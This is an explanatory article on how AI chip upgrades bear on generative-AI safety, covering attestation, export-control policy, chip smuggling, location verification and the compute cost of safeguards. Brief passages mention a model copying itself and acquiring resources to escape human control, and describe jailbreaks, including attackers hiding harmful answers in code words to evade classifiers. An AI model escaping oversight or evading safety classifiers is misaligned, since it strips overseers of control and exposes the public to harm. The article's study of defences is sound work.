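# AI chip upgrades and the safety of generative AI: what hardware can and cannot do

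## What does an AI chip upgrade change, and which safety problems could it touch?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical structures behind systems such as ChatGPT. The best-known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), and Google designs its own chip, the TPU. Manufacturers release a new generation every year or two. Nvidia's recent generations are, from oldest to newest, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A new generation computes faster, which makes generative AI (models that produce content such as text, images and code) cheaper to build and run. It may also add security functions, which some researchers and lawmakers want to use to check who develops powerful AI and what they do with it. Faster computing and new security functions affect different aspects of safety.

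### What the chip computes

A neural network consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To turn an input into an output, the chip multiplies the input by the weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, where the process repeats. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of text. During inference, which follows training, the weights stay fixed and the chip uses them to answer a user.

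As a rule of thumb, training a standard model that uses all its weights for every token (a word or a piece of one) takes about six FLOP per weight per token, and inference takes about two. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need about 500 years to do this, and ten thousand of them together would need about 18 days. To produce a 500-token answer from the finished model, one such chip would need less than a fifth of a second of arithmetic. Doubling the chip's speed would cut the training time to nine days, or halve the number of chips needed to finish in 18.

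Inference speed also depends on how quickly the chip can read the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per weight, the example model fills 140 gigabytes, and the hardware must read all of it to produce each new token. With memory that delivers 4.2 terabytes a second, a lone user gets about thirty tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Operators can produce more tokens per reading by serving many users at once. A memory upgrade can therefore improve inference more than faster arithmetic can.

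The links between chips matter most in training. The largest models do not fit on a few chips, so developers train them on many processors racked and cabled together, according to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity. Training slows as the chips sit farther apart. Counting only FLOP, the author estimates that about 10,000 laptops could have trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in a month, but considers that setup infeasible, largely because the connections would be slow.

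### What the chip can prove, and what it can hide

A chip has security functions as well as the speed, memory and links that determine what it can compute. These functions control what an outsider can find out about the chip and what its own operator cannot find out. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia builds them, starting with the silicon.

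The lowest layer is a secret key that Nvidia fuses into the GPU to serve as the chip's identity. The key can produce digital signatures, which let anyone with the matching public key check that a message came from this chip and has not been altered. The next layer is the firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and runs its basic functions. Nvidia signs its firmware, and a start-up routine called secure boot blocks any version without a valid signature. Hardware locks then prevent changes until the next reset. As a result, an owner who wants the chip to give false reports about itself cannot simply load new firmware that does so.

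Attestation is a signed statement from the chip that identifies it and the firmware or software it runs, and that outside parties can check. In Nvidia's version, a program on the server requests measurements from the GPU, which are essentially fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The GPU signs them with its own credentials. The program then sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the expected values Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The request to the GPU also includes a new random number, so that the chip's owner cannot reuse an old report that passed.

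People can easily read too much into a passed attestation check. Intel (2026) publishes a sample report for a system with Blackwell GPUs. It lists the hardware model, the driver and firmware versions, whether the certificates are valid, and whether secure boot is on and debugging is off. It includes nothing about users' questions to a model or the model's answers.

Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of the machine that even the operator cannot see into. Companies have long encrypted data in storage and in transit, but an ordinary processor works on readable data, which whoever controls the machine can also read. A GPU cannot provide this protection alone. According to Intel's documentation, it relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. The two exchange keys and then encrypt everything that passes between them. Usually the sender places encrypted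 data in shared memory, and the receiver fetches it and decrypts it inside its own protected area.

When eight Hopper GPUs work together in this mode, the traffic between them is unencrypted, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Blackwell encrypts it. A large model spread over several chips sends a lot of data over those links, so a spy with a probe can read less on the newer system. Neither generation offers complete protection. The white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the design covers, which is a serious exception if the chip's owner is the adversary.

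The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for secure components in chips or related hardware that support rules on how people may use the chips. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that iPhones already use such a mechanism to block unauthorised apps, and many video games use one to prevent cheating. It adds that AI chips in wide use already have many of the necessary features.

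### A present example

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service for owners and tenants of data-centre GPUs. A small program on each server collects readings on power, temperature, errors and utilisation and sends them to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view the whole fleet. The service also runs attestation, daily or on demand. According to Nvidia's May 2026 post introducing the general release, the service supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but attestation is available only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

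This upgrade extends an existing safety function to more settings. Nvidia's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, limits the restriction to Fleet Intelligence on machines that are not in confidential-computing mode. Hopper chips can already attest in confidential-computing mode. Intel lists the Hopper H100 beside the Blackwell B200 as a supported GPU, and Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for a single GPU as identical on both. The newer generations add attestation in everyday use, without the special processors and configuration that confidential computing requires.

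For oversight, a check needs to work in the everyday setting, because one that works only on specially configured machines will miss most of the others. New functions also arrive unevenly. Hopper chips already in data centres keep running whether or not a newer service can attest them, and a rule that relied on Fleet Intelligence's attestation would not cover them. The service's reach is modest so far. In a press release of 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it covered over 100,000 GPUs and that, to combat smuggling, Nvidia would require its use by cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds").

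### Which harms are at issue

Misuse is the most familiar worry. The danger comes from the user, who asks a working model for help with something harmful and gets it. The Asterisk essay mentions disinformation, cyberattacks, deepfakes and, at the extreme, a pandemic-class virus or a chemical weapon.

Theft of model weights is a separate problem, though it often leads to misuse. The 140 gigabytes in the earlier example are the entire finished model, and they fit on a cheap portable drive. As long as no one else has that file, the developer can watch for dangerous requests and close the accounts that send them. A thief with a copy escapes this monitoring and can retrain the model to stop refusing. Chip security is directly relevant because the weights must be in a chip's memory whenever the model runs. CNAS expects research on hardening AI chips to help developers guard against such theft.

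Another safety problem is a model acting against its instructions, which can happen without anyone intending harm. The 2023 Asterisk essay stated that nobody knew how to train a model to refuse harmful actions consistently, and raised the concern that future models might be too capable for people to supervise. An early test by a research group then named ARC Evals examined whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources, which might let it escape human control. Such an escape could begin on lawfully bought chips in the developer's own data centre, with no thief or terrorist involved.

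### Three questions about the same chip

Debates about chips and safety involve three separate questions: who has the chips, what the holders use them for, and how the model running on them behaves. These debates go wrong when people treat an answer to one question as an answer to another.

Security functions can help most with tracking who has the chips. The Asterisk essay proposes a registry in which an agency would record every chip's owner and update the entry at every sale. This could work because fewer than two dozen facilities could make advanced AI chips when the essay was written, and manufacturers already mark each chip with a number that is hard to remove. A key fused into the chip improves on a printed number because it lets the chip prove its identity over a network, without an in-person inspection. With a distance measurement as well, the chip may be able to prove roughly where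 it is. But the key identifies only the chip, so someone still has to keep honest records of who bought it and find out who rents time on it. Speed, memory and links matter only indirectly, by changing how many chips a developer needs and therefore how small a stockpile is worth tracking.

Hardware features now on sale can only partly verify what a chip is being used for. Attestation can show that a GPU runs genuine firmware and a known driver, but not whether it is training a new model or forecasting the weather. Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, suggested that chips store occasional snapshots of their work, which a regulator could compare with a training plan the developer had registered in advance. According to the Asterisk essay that describes the scheme, parts of it were still open research. Confidential computing can make such checks harder because it protects a company's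 weights from a prying cloud operator but also hides a malicious customer's work from an operator who might otherwise have noticed it. Any scheme for checking use has to overcome this secrecy while still protecting the weights.

No chip function determines how a model behaves. Behaviour comes from the model's weights and the software around them, so moving the same weights from a Hopper GPU to a Vera Rubin one will not make the model more honest or obedient. A chip with a valid key, in an approved country, under its registered owner, can pass every check and still run a model that deceives its users. Hardware can help people working on this problem, for instance by giving them more compute for tests. But somebody has to devise the tests and decide what counts as a pass, and the Asterisk essay says that a system of control over chips is "only as good as the standards it enforces".

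### How compute became a safety lever

The idea of compute governance, or using control over chips and computing power to steer or check AI development, predates the products. In 2020, according to the Asterisk essay, OpenAI researchers pointed out that chips are physical objects that people can count, track and inspect. The United States imposed sweeping controls on exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, CNAS notes, the Commerce Department invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of dangerous models and so qualify for an exemption. RAND, a policy research institute, responded to that invitation in a 2024 working paper. In January of that year, CNAS (2024) proposed starting with operating licences in firmware, then introducing chips that show lasting evidence of tampering, and eventually chips that resist it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the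 general theory in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), arguing that compute is easier to detect, measure and withhold than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treated the protection of weights, location checks and offline licensing as parts of one programme.

Members of Congress singled out the location checks in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to keep exported AI chips from reaching China through third countries. The main American chip industry association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were untested and perhaps infeasible. Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite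 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but within weeks it announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the announcement came amid heavy scrutiny of the company's compliance with export controls.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. It defines a "chip security mechanism" as hardware, firmware, software or a periodic on-site audit, and the Commerce Department would choose among them, so the bill does not necessarily require new chips. In early December congressional leaders cleared the measure for inclusion in the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which covers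 chipmaking equipment. As Eastland describes them in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, all three concern who gets chips, access to chips or the tools to make them. None was yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

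## Do faster chips make generative AI safer or more dangerous?

The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China by generation, so its effect depends partly on how much faster each generation is. With faster chips, a project needs fewer of them, and its hardware cost and electricity use usually fall too, though rarely all by the same factor. Both careful and careless developers benefit from these savings.

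### How quickly chips improve

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the performance of AI chips sold each quarter with the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. It grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips. A GB300, from the later Blackwell Ultra line, offers 2.33 times the performance per dollar of Hopper's H100. Epoch AI used peak speeds from specification sheets, so the gain on a real job can differ substantially.

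Electricity use per operation is also falling. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reported that performance per watt doubles every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, also gives 40% annual growth but a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29% a year. It compares two Nvidia chips released four years apart, the newer of which does three times as much computation per watt, or about 32% more each year.

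The newest upgrade is from Blackwell Ultra to Vera Rubin. The most useful common test is MLPerf Training, which measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Chip companies and cloud providers submit their own times, and the industry body MLCommons publishes them. In the November 2026 round, NVIDIA (2026) claimed up to twice Blackwell Ultra's performance for Vera Rubin. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, lists NVIDIA's times for the test based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Using 1,024 chips each, Rubin took 4.14 minutes and the GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) took 8.03, which makes Rubin about 1.9 times as fast.

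Other companies' results come close to that. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, ran the same test in 17.65 minutes on 256 Rubin GPUs. Google needed 31.96 minutes on 256 GB300s, which makes Rubin about 1.8 times as fast. Both companies have a commercial interest in the comparison, since CoreWeave's business depends on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia owns shares in it, while Google makes a rival chip. CoreWeave advertises a larger gain of 2.7 times, measured against its own result on the older GB200, but MLCommons has not verified that calculation.

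Some of the improvement between rounds comes from software. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Nvidia raised performance on unchanged hardware by 20% to 85%, depending on the model. It also cautions that the rankings do not compare chips alone, because networks, server design and tuning affect the results.

Nvidia claims a much larger improvement for inference. The Russian site ServerNews, in *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, reports a more than tenfold gain in output per watt over the GB300 when running AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. This is a preliminary vendor claim that MLCommons has not yet confirmed. The near-doubling in training speed has reasonable support from published benchmark times, although the Rubin times come from Nvidia and a company it partly owns.

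### What a large training run needs

The number of chips a training run needs is the total FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip completes in the time available. For example, a developer might want to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly that of an H100, might average 40% of its peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The run then takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, so the developer needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If the chips were 2.5 times as fast, the developer could use about 11,600 for the same 100 days, or keep all 29,000 and finish in 40 days.

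At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 for an H100, the original 29,000 chips cost about $750 million, but they remain useful after the run. If they last four years, the 100-day run accounts for only about $50 million of the purchase price, excluding servers, networking, electricity and staff. Because GB300s offer more performance per dollar, buying the same computing power would cost about $320 million, and the run's share would be about $22 million.

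As chips improve, the number needed for a given job can fall much faster than the hardware cost. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar, so each H100 was about 100 times as fast. The same job therefore needed about one-hundredth as many chips, at one-seventeenth of the hardware cost. This makes large projects harder to detect by counting chips, and the difficulty grows faster than the fall in cost would suggest.

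Even the original 29,000 chips would be only about 0.2% of the global stock reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026). At roughly 1,000 watts each, they would draw 29 megawatts before cooling. The faster chips would draw about 12 megawatts if each used the same power, although newer chips often use more.

A developer with a very large data centre can also finish a training run too quickly for occasional inspections to catch it. Colossus 2, a SpaceX system, has 550,000 Blackwell chips, according to Hardwareluxx. If each were 2.5 times as fast as the chip in the example, and the work divided perfectly among them, the system would finish in about two days. According to Epoch AI, GPT-3's two-week training run would have taken under two hours on the original Colossus. An inspector could not overlook a site of that size but would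 have little time to notice a particular run inside it.

A chip registry like the one the Asterisk essay proposed would therefore need a lower reporting limit after each upgrade. If the limit were 29,000 chips, the example run would drop below it as soon as the developer bought the faster chips. The leading companies' newest runs would probably stay above it, because those companies keep buying more chips. The registry would no longer cover smaller developers repeating what the leaders did a few years earlier.

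### Who gains from cheaper compute

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why both groups advance at once. They treat AI development as two conversions. Hardware turns money into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance, by which they mean a direct measure such as a model's error on test data. In their notation, a developer who invests *i* dollars gets performance

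*p = fₐ(fₕ(i))*

where *fₕ* stands for the hardware and *fₐ* for the algorithms. An improvement in either has two consequences. The "access effect" is that a given performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys higher performance, including for whoever was already ahead.

In their illustration, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and at first none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two lack. GPT-4, made by OpenAI, a large investor, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the example run. It showed new abilities in mathematics and coding.

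Chips account for only part of this spread. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 200. They estimate that hardware price-performance doubled about every two years, which would cut the cost by a factor of four over the period. Better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, which would cut it by a factor of about 40. Together these give a factor of 160, close to the observed fall, with most of the reduction coming from algorithms.

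If algorithms didn't improve, cheaper chips would spread a capability slowly. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, the cost of the chips for the example run would take almost six years to fall from $750 million to $75 million. By then, a leading developer that still spent $750 million could train with 10²⁷ FLOP. But leading developers spend more each year, and Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that leaders' investment in training compute doubles every two years.

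The leaders may also pay less for the same computation. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 gives 2.33 times as much. Epoch AI prices the TPU at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit margin. It cautions that an outside buyer would pay more for the TPU, but Google itself does get the lower cost.

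The leader can still lose its advantage on a task that has a performance ceiling, because near the ceiling more compute gains it almost nothing and everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, which classifiers had essentially solved by the early 2000s. If a harmful skill had a similar ceiling, extra compute would give the leader's model no further advantage in quality once others reached it.

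Some risky models can be trained without a large investor. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, or about three days on a single chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Compute was not the barrier to training such models even before the latest upgrades, so faster chips change little here. Pilz and colleagues warn that biological tools of this kind could help someone develop a weapon, but they expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, where faster chips matter more.

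People can also use a capable model without training one. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, the new holder pays only for inference, which is getting cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Better chips and more efficient models and software all contributed to that drop. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that if chips run short, access to the best models would become more expensive, but small, cheap models would still soon match today's best.

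### Whether defenders can use the head start

Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading AI companies could use their advantage for defense. The first company with a model that is good at hacking could use it to find and fix software flaws before weaker models in other hands can exploit them. If performance reached a ceiling, the company could still run more copies of its model than an attacker could.

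The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts. If only chips improve, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget is almost six years behind. If algorithms also improve as fast as they did for image recognition, the gap shrinks to about 21 months. Language models may improve at a different rate, but by this estimate, the price of chips accounts for little of the delay. Stolen or published weights remove the delay altogether.

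The company must also notice what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that, without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after release, when attackers can use them too. Any defence must then reach the people who need it. A hospital running old software remains exposed until somebody installs the fix, however early the leading company's model found the flaw.

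A head start may help defenders much less in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. They conclude that spreading capabilities in such fields may be an unacceptable risk, and that governments should prepare early to restrict them. Their case for relying on better-equipped defenders is therefore much stronger for software, where fixes can be quick to make and easy to copy.

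### What safeguards cost

Cheaper compute can also make safeguards more affordable. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has developed constitutional classifiers. These are additional models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block material on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this version also raised compute costs by 23.7%.

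*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the original system, which checked answers separately from questions. Attackers could therefore hide a harmful answer in code words that made sense only beside the request. The first change was a new classifier that read both together. It roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but it used 50% more compute than the old system.

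The team then arranged the classifiers in two stages. A small model reads every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger, more accurate model. This arrangement, newer models and other engineering improvements together cut the computation the combined classifier needs by a factor of 5.4.

The last large reduction in compute came from probes. As a model produces each token, it computes many intermediate values, called activations, which it normally discards. A linear probe multiplies these values by learned weights and adds up the results to score how likely the conversation is to be harmful. During training, the researchers averaged scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not get a whole answer flagged. A probe that reads 10,000 activations needs about 20,000 FLOP per token, which is negligible next to the roughly 140 billion needed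 by a model with 70 billion weights.

The finished system uses a fortieth as much computing power as the combined classifier, and Anthropic puts the total computing overhead at about 1%. It refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of deployment, compared with 0.38% for the first version. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works across most questions on a subject. These results come from the developer's own tests, which covered only weapons-related questions. Experts working outside the official testing programme had found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version.

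This improvement came from better design. Faster chips alone would have left the overhead at 23.7%, because they speed up the main model and the classifier equally. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on inference. The first classifiers would add $237 million and the newer ones about $10 million. A chip with twice the performance per dollar would cut the first figure to about $119 million, but it would also halve the main bill, so a competitor without classifiers would keep the same percentage advantage. Cheaper compute lowers the overhead percentage only if the company keeps the safeguard the same size while the main model grows.

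The cost of monitoring agents depends mainly on the size of the monitor. If a second model of the same size reads everything an agent writes, the amount of computation roughly doubles. A monitor with a tenth as many weights adds about 10%. The cost can rise by less than the computation does, because a model that reads finished text can process many tokens each time it loads its weights from memory. A two-stage design would reduce the cost further. As chips get cheaper, a company could afford to use a larger monitor or check every action instead of a sample.

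Evaluations, the tests that developers run before releasing a model, can take little compute. Generating a million answers of 500 tokens each from a model with 70 billion weights takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 0.001% of the compute needed to train such a model on 15 trillion tokens. Tests of agents run for longer, but by the same estimate a thousand tests of a million tokens each would take only about 0.002% of the training compute. Cheaper chips therefore remove only a small obstacle to tests like these. Finding people who can design a good test and interpret the results is probably harder than getting the compute.

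Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can also lead to safeguards that need little compute. Anthropic says its probes build on that research. Running a working probe takes almost no compute, so extra compute mainly helps with the experiments needed to develop it.

### Where the savings go

As chips have delivered more computing power per dollar, buyers have so far bought much more computing power. Epoch AI's data show that quarterly spending on the chips it tracks rose from about $39 billion at the end of 2024 to about $60 billion a year later, after inflation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with the 1.5 times that better price-performance alone would give. Total electricity use is rising too, because companies install chips faster than efficiency improves.

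These figures do not separate safety from capability, because the same chip can train a more powerful model and test it for dangerous behaviour. But they are evidence that cheaper chips do not leave companies with spare capacity for safety. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI. While that lasts, using a chip to run a safety monitor means not using it to serve customers or train the next model.

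The history of Anthropic's classifiers is consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues write that the original version's compute overhead and refusal rate "limited the deployment viability of their system". The company's researchers cut the overhead to about 1% rather than wait for cheaper chips to lower its cost in dollars. This is one safeguard at one company, but it suggests that developers adopt safeguards more readily when they take a small share of compute, whatever a chip costs. Measuring the overall split would require a developer's records of how much chip time went to safeguards and testing, and how much to training and customers.

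## Can a chip verify where it is, and what does that protect?

A registry can record who bought an AI chip, but the record becomes wrong as soon as somebody ships the chip elsewhere without reporting it. American export controls have the same weakness. If a company in Malaysia lawfully imports a chip and the chip is later moved to Shenzhen, the US government has no routine way of finding out. Location verification checks where a chip is, usually by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a signal. Developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100, and Congress is considering a bill that would make it one accepted way to track exported chips.

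### Measuring distance with a clock

The method needs a landmark, a trusted server at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signed number. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. As in attestation, the new number stops the owner from reusing an old answer. No other machine can produce the signature as long as the key stays inside the chip.

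The clock reading sets a maximum distance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If *v* is that speed and *t* is the time for the round trip, the distance *d* between chip and landmark satisfies

*d ≤ v × t / 2*

If a reply arrives after 12 milliseconds, the signal took at most 6 milliseconds each way. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip could be anywhere within 1,200 km. A cautious verifier would extend the limit to 1,800 km, because the owner could in principle build a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond.

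Even a circle that wide can be useful. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur. A 12-millisecond reply rules out mainland China and the island of Hainan, whose southern tip is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. It does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since much of Indonesia is also within range.

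Real networks loosen the limit because cables rarely run straight and network equipment takes time to pass signals on. If a chip is 600 km from the landmark but its traffic follows 900 km of cable through another city, light takes 9 milliseconds to make the round trip. If routers and signing add another 3, the landmark measures 12 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 1,200 km, twice the true distance. The verifier can tighten the limit by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply, since congestion varies from minute to minute, but using a landmark closer to the data centre helps more.

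These errors all make the chip seem farther away than it is. Tampering with the connection has the same effect because attackers can add delay but cannot remove it, as Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. A smuggler might put a fast computer next to the landmark, but it would still have to wait for the distant chip's signature. So unless someone extracts the key, a legitimate chip failing the check is a bigger risk than a smuggled chip passing it.

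Supporters disagree about how precise the method is. Dorsey, who was a policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, expects it to identify the country. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gives an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km). Confirming that a chip is within 80 km of a single landmark would require a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, after subtracting any signing time the verifier knows the chip cannot avoid. The landmark would have to be in or near the same city as the chip. Ruling out a country is harder from a landmark near its border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule out China, while the one in Singapore could accept 12.

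Satellite navigation is a poor substitute because, according to Transformer, GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

Transformer reports that the H100 demonstration used ordinary servers from Google's cloud as landmarks, which suggests a tracking system could rent much of what it needs. The demonstration also shows that Hopper-generation chips, which are already in data centres, can take part without changes to the chip. It is weaker evidence about performance, because neither Transformer nor the two advocates who cite it report how far off the measured distances were or whether anyone tried to cheat.

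A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected. The landmark then gets no reply, and the verifier learns only that the chip has stopped responding. Broken and retired chips stop responding too, so someone has to investigate each case. Location verification can show investigators where to start, but according to Transformer, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls has extremely limited resources.

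### How much smuggling there is

Smuggling usually begins with a legal sale. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country lawfully imports the chips, then somebody relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. He said some shipments contain a handful of GPUs and others 10,000, enough to fill the racks of a data centre.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. The Fund gives no range for the number of chips, although nobody can know the size of a hidden trade that precisely. The figures work out to $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. Epoch AI's price for an H100 was $26,000, so the estimate may include a black-market premium or the cost of the surrounding server.

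Other evidence points to a trade of similar size. A Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China through Southeast Asian ports over three months. That rate would come to $4 billion a year, though the investigation and the 2024 estimate may cover different periods. Dorsey refers to a single smuggling ring with $2.5 billion in sales, half the lower estimate for all of 2024.

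If 140,000 smuggled chips were all as fast as an H100, they would make up about 1% of the global stock that Epoch AI counted in January 2026. They could still matter a great deal to one developer, because they would be enough for almost five simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, at 29,000 chips each. To use them this way, the developer would have to gather them in a few large, well-connected clusters, which is difficult when chips are traded in small lots.

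In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a release from the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In November 2025 the department had indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. The government still has to prove these accusations in court, but they involve the same route through third countries that Grunewald describes.

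Nvidia has since changed its account. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a trip to Taiwan that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he traced the smuggled chips to "our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. His admission settles whether smuggling happens, but its scale is still uncertain.

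The senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, as is the Justice Department. He said Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of falsely claiming to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. She said in her opening statement that some of them were now reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

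If Warren is right, counting chips by hand failed to catch the kind of customer it should have caught. A timed signal would have an advantage because the verifier can send one at any hour without entering the building. The customer would still have to keep the chips connected, but the verifier would notice a refusal within a day.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act began as a bill on location verification. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version in May 2025. According to The Lobby's *H.R. 3447*, it would have required AI chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they were exported. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to impose the requirement. Huizenga also drafted an amendment that year to add the measure to the annual defence bill, but it did not become law.

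The bill then became more flexible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records. By then the 180 days had become a year, as Rehman noted. A later text, which Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the new defence bill in June, would let Commerce accept any of the following:

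- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- timed signals from a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- another method, or a combination, that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could require different methods for different regions and companies. It would have 210 days to report on the options, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the requirement could take effect as late as the end of December 2027. It would apply to data-centre AI chips sent abroad, but not to chips inside the United States. The bill defines destinations of concern as countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, and any others that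 Commerce adds.

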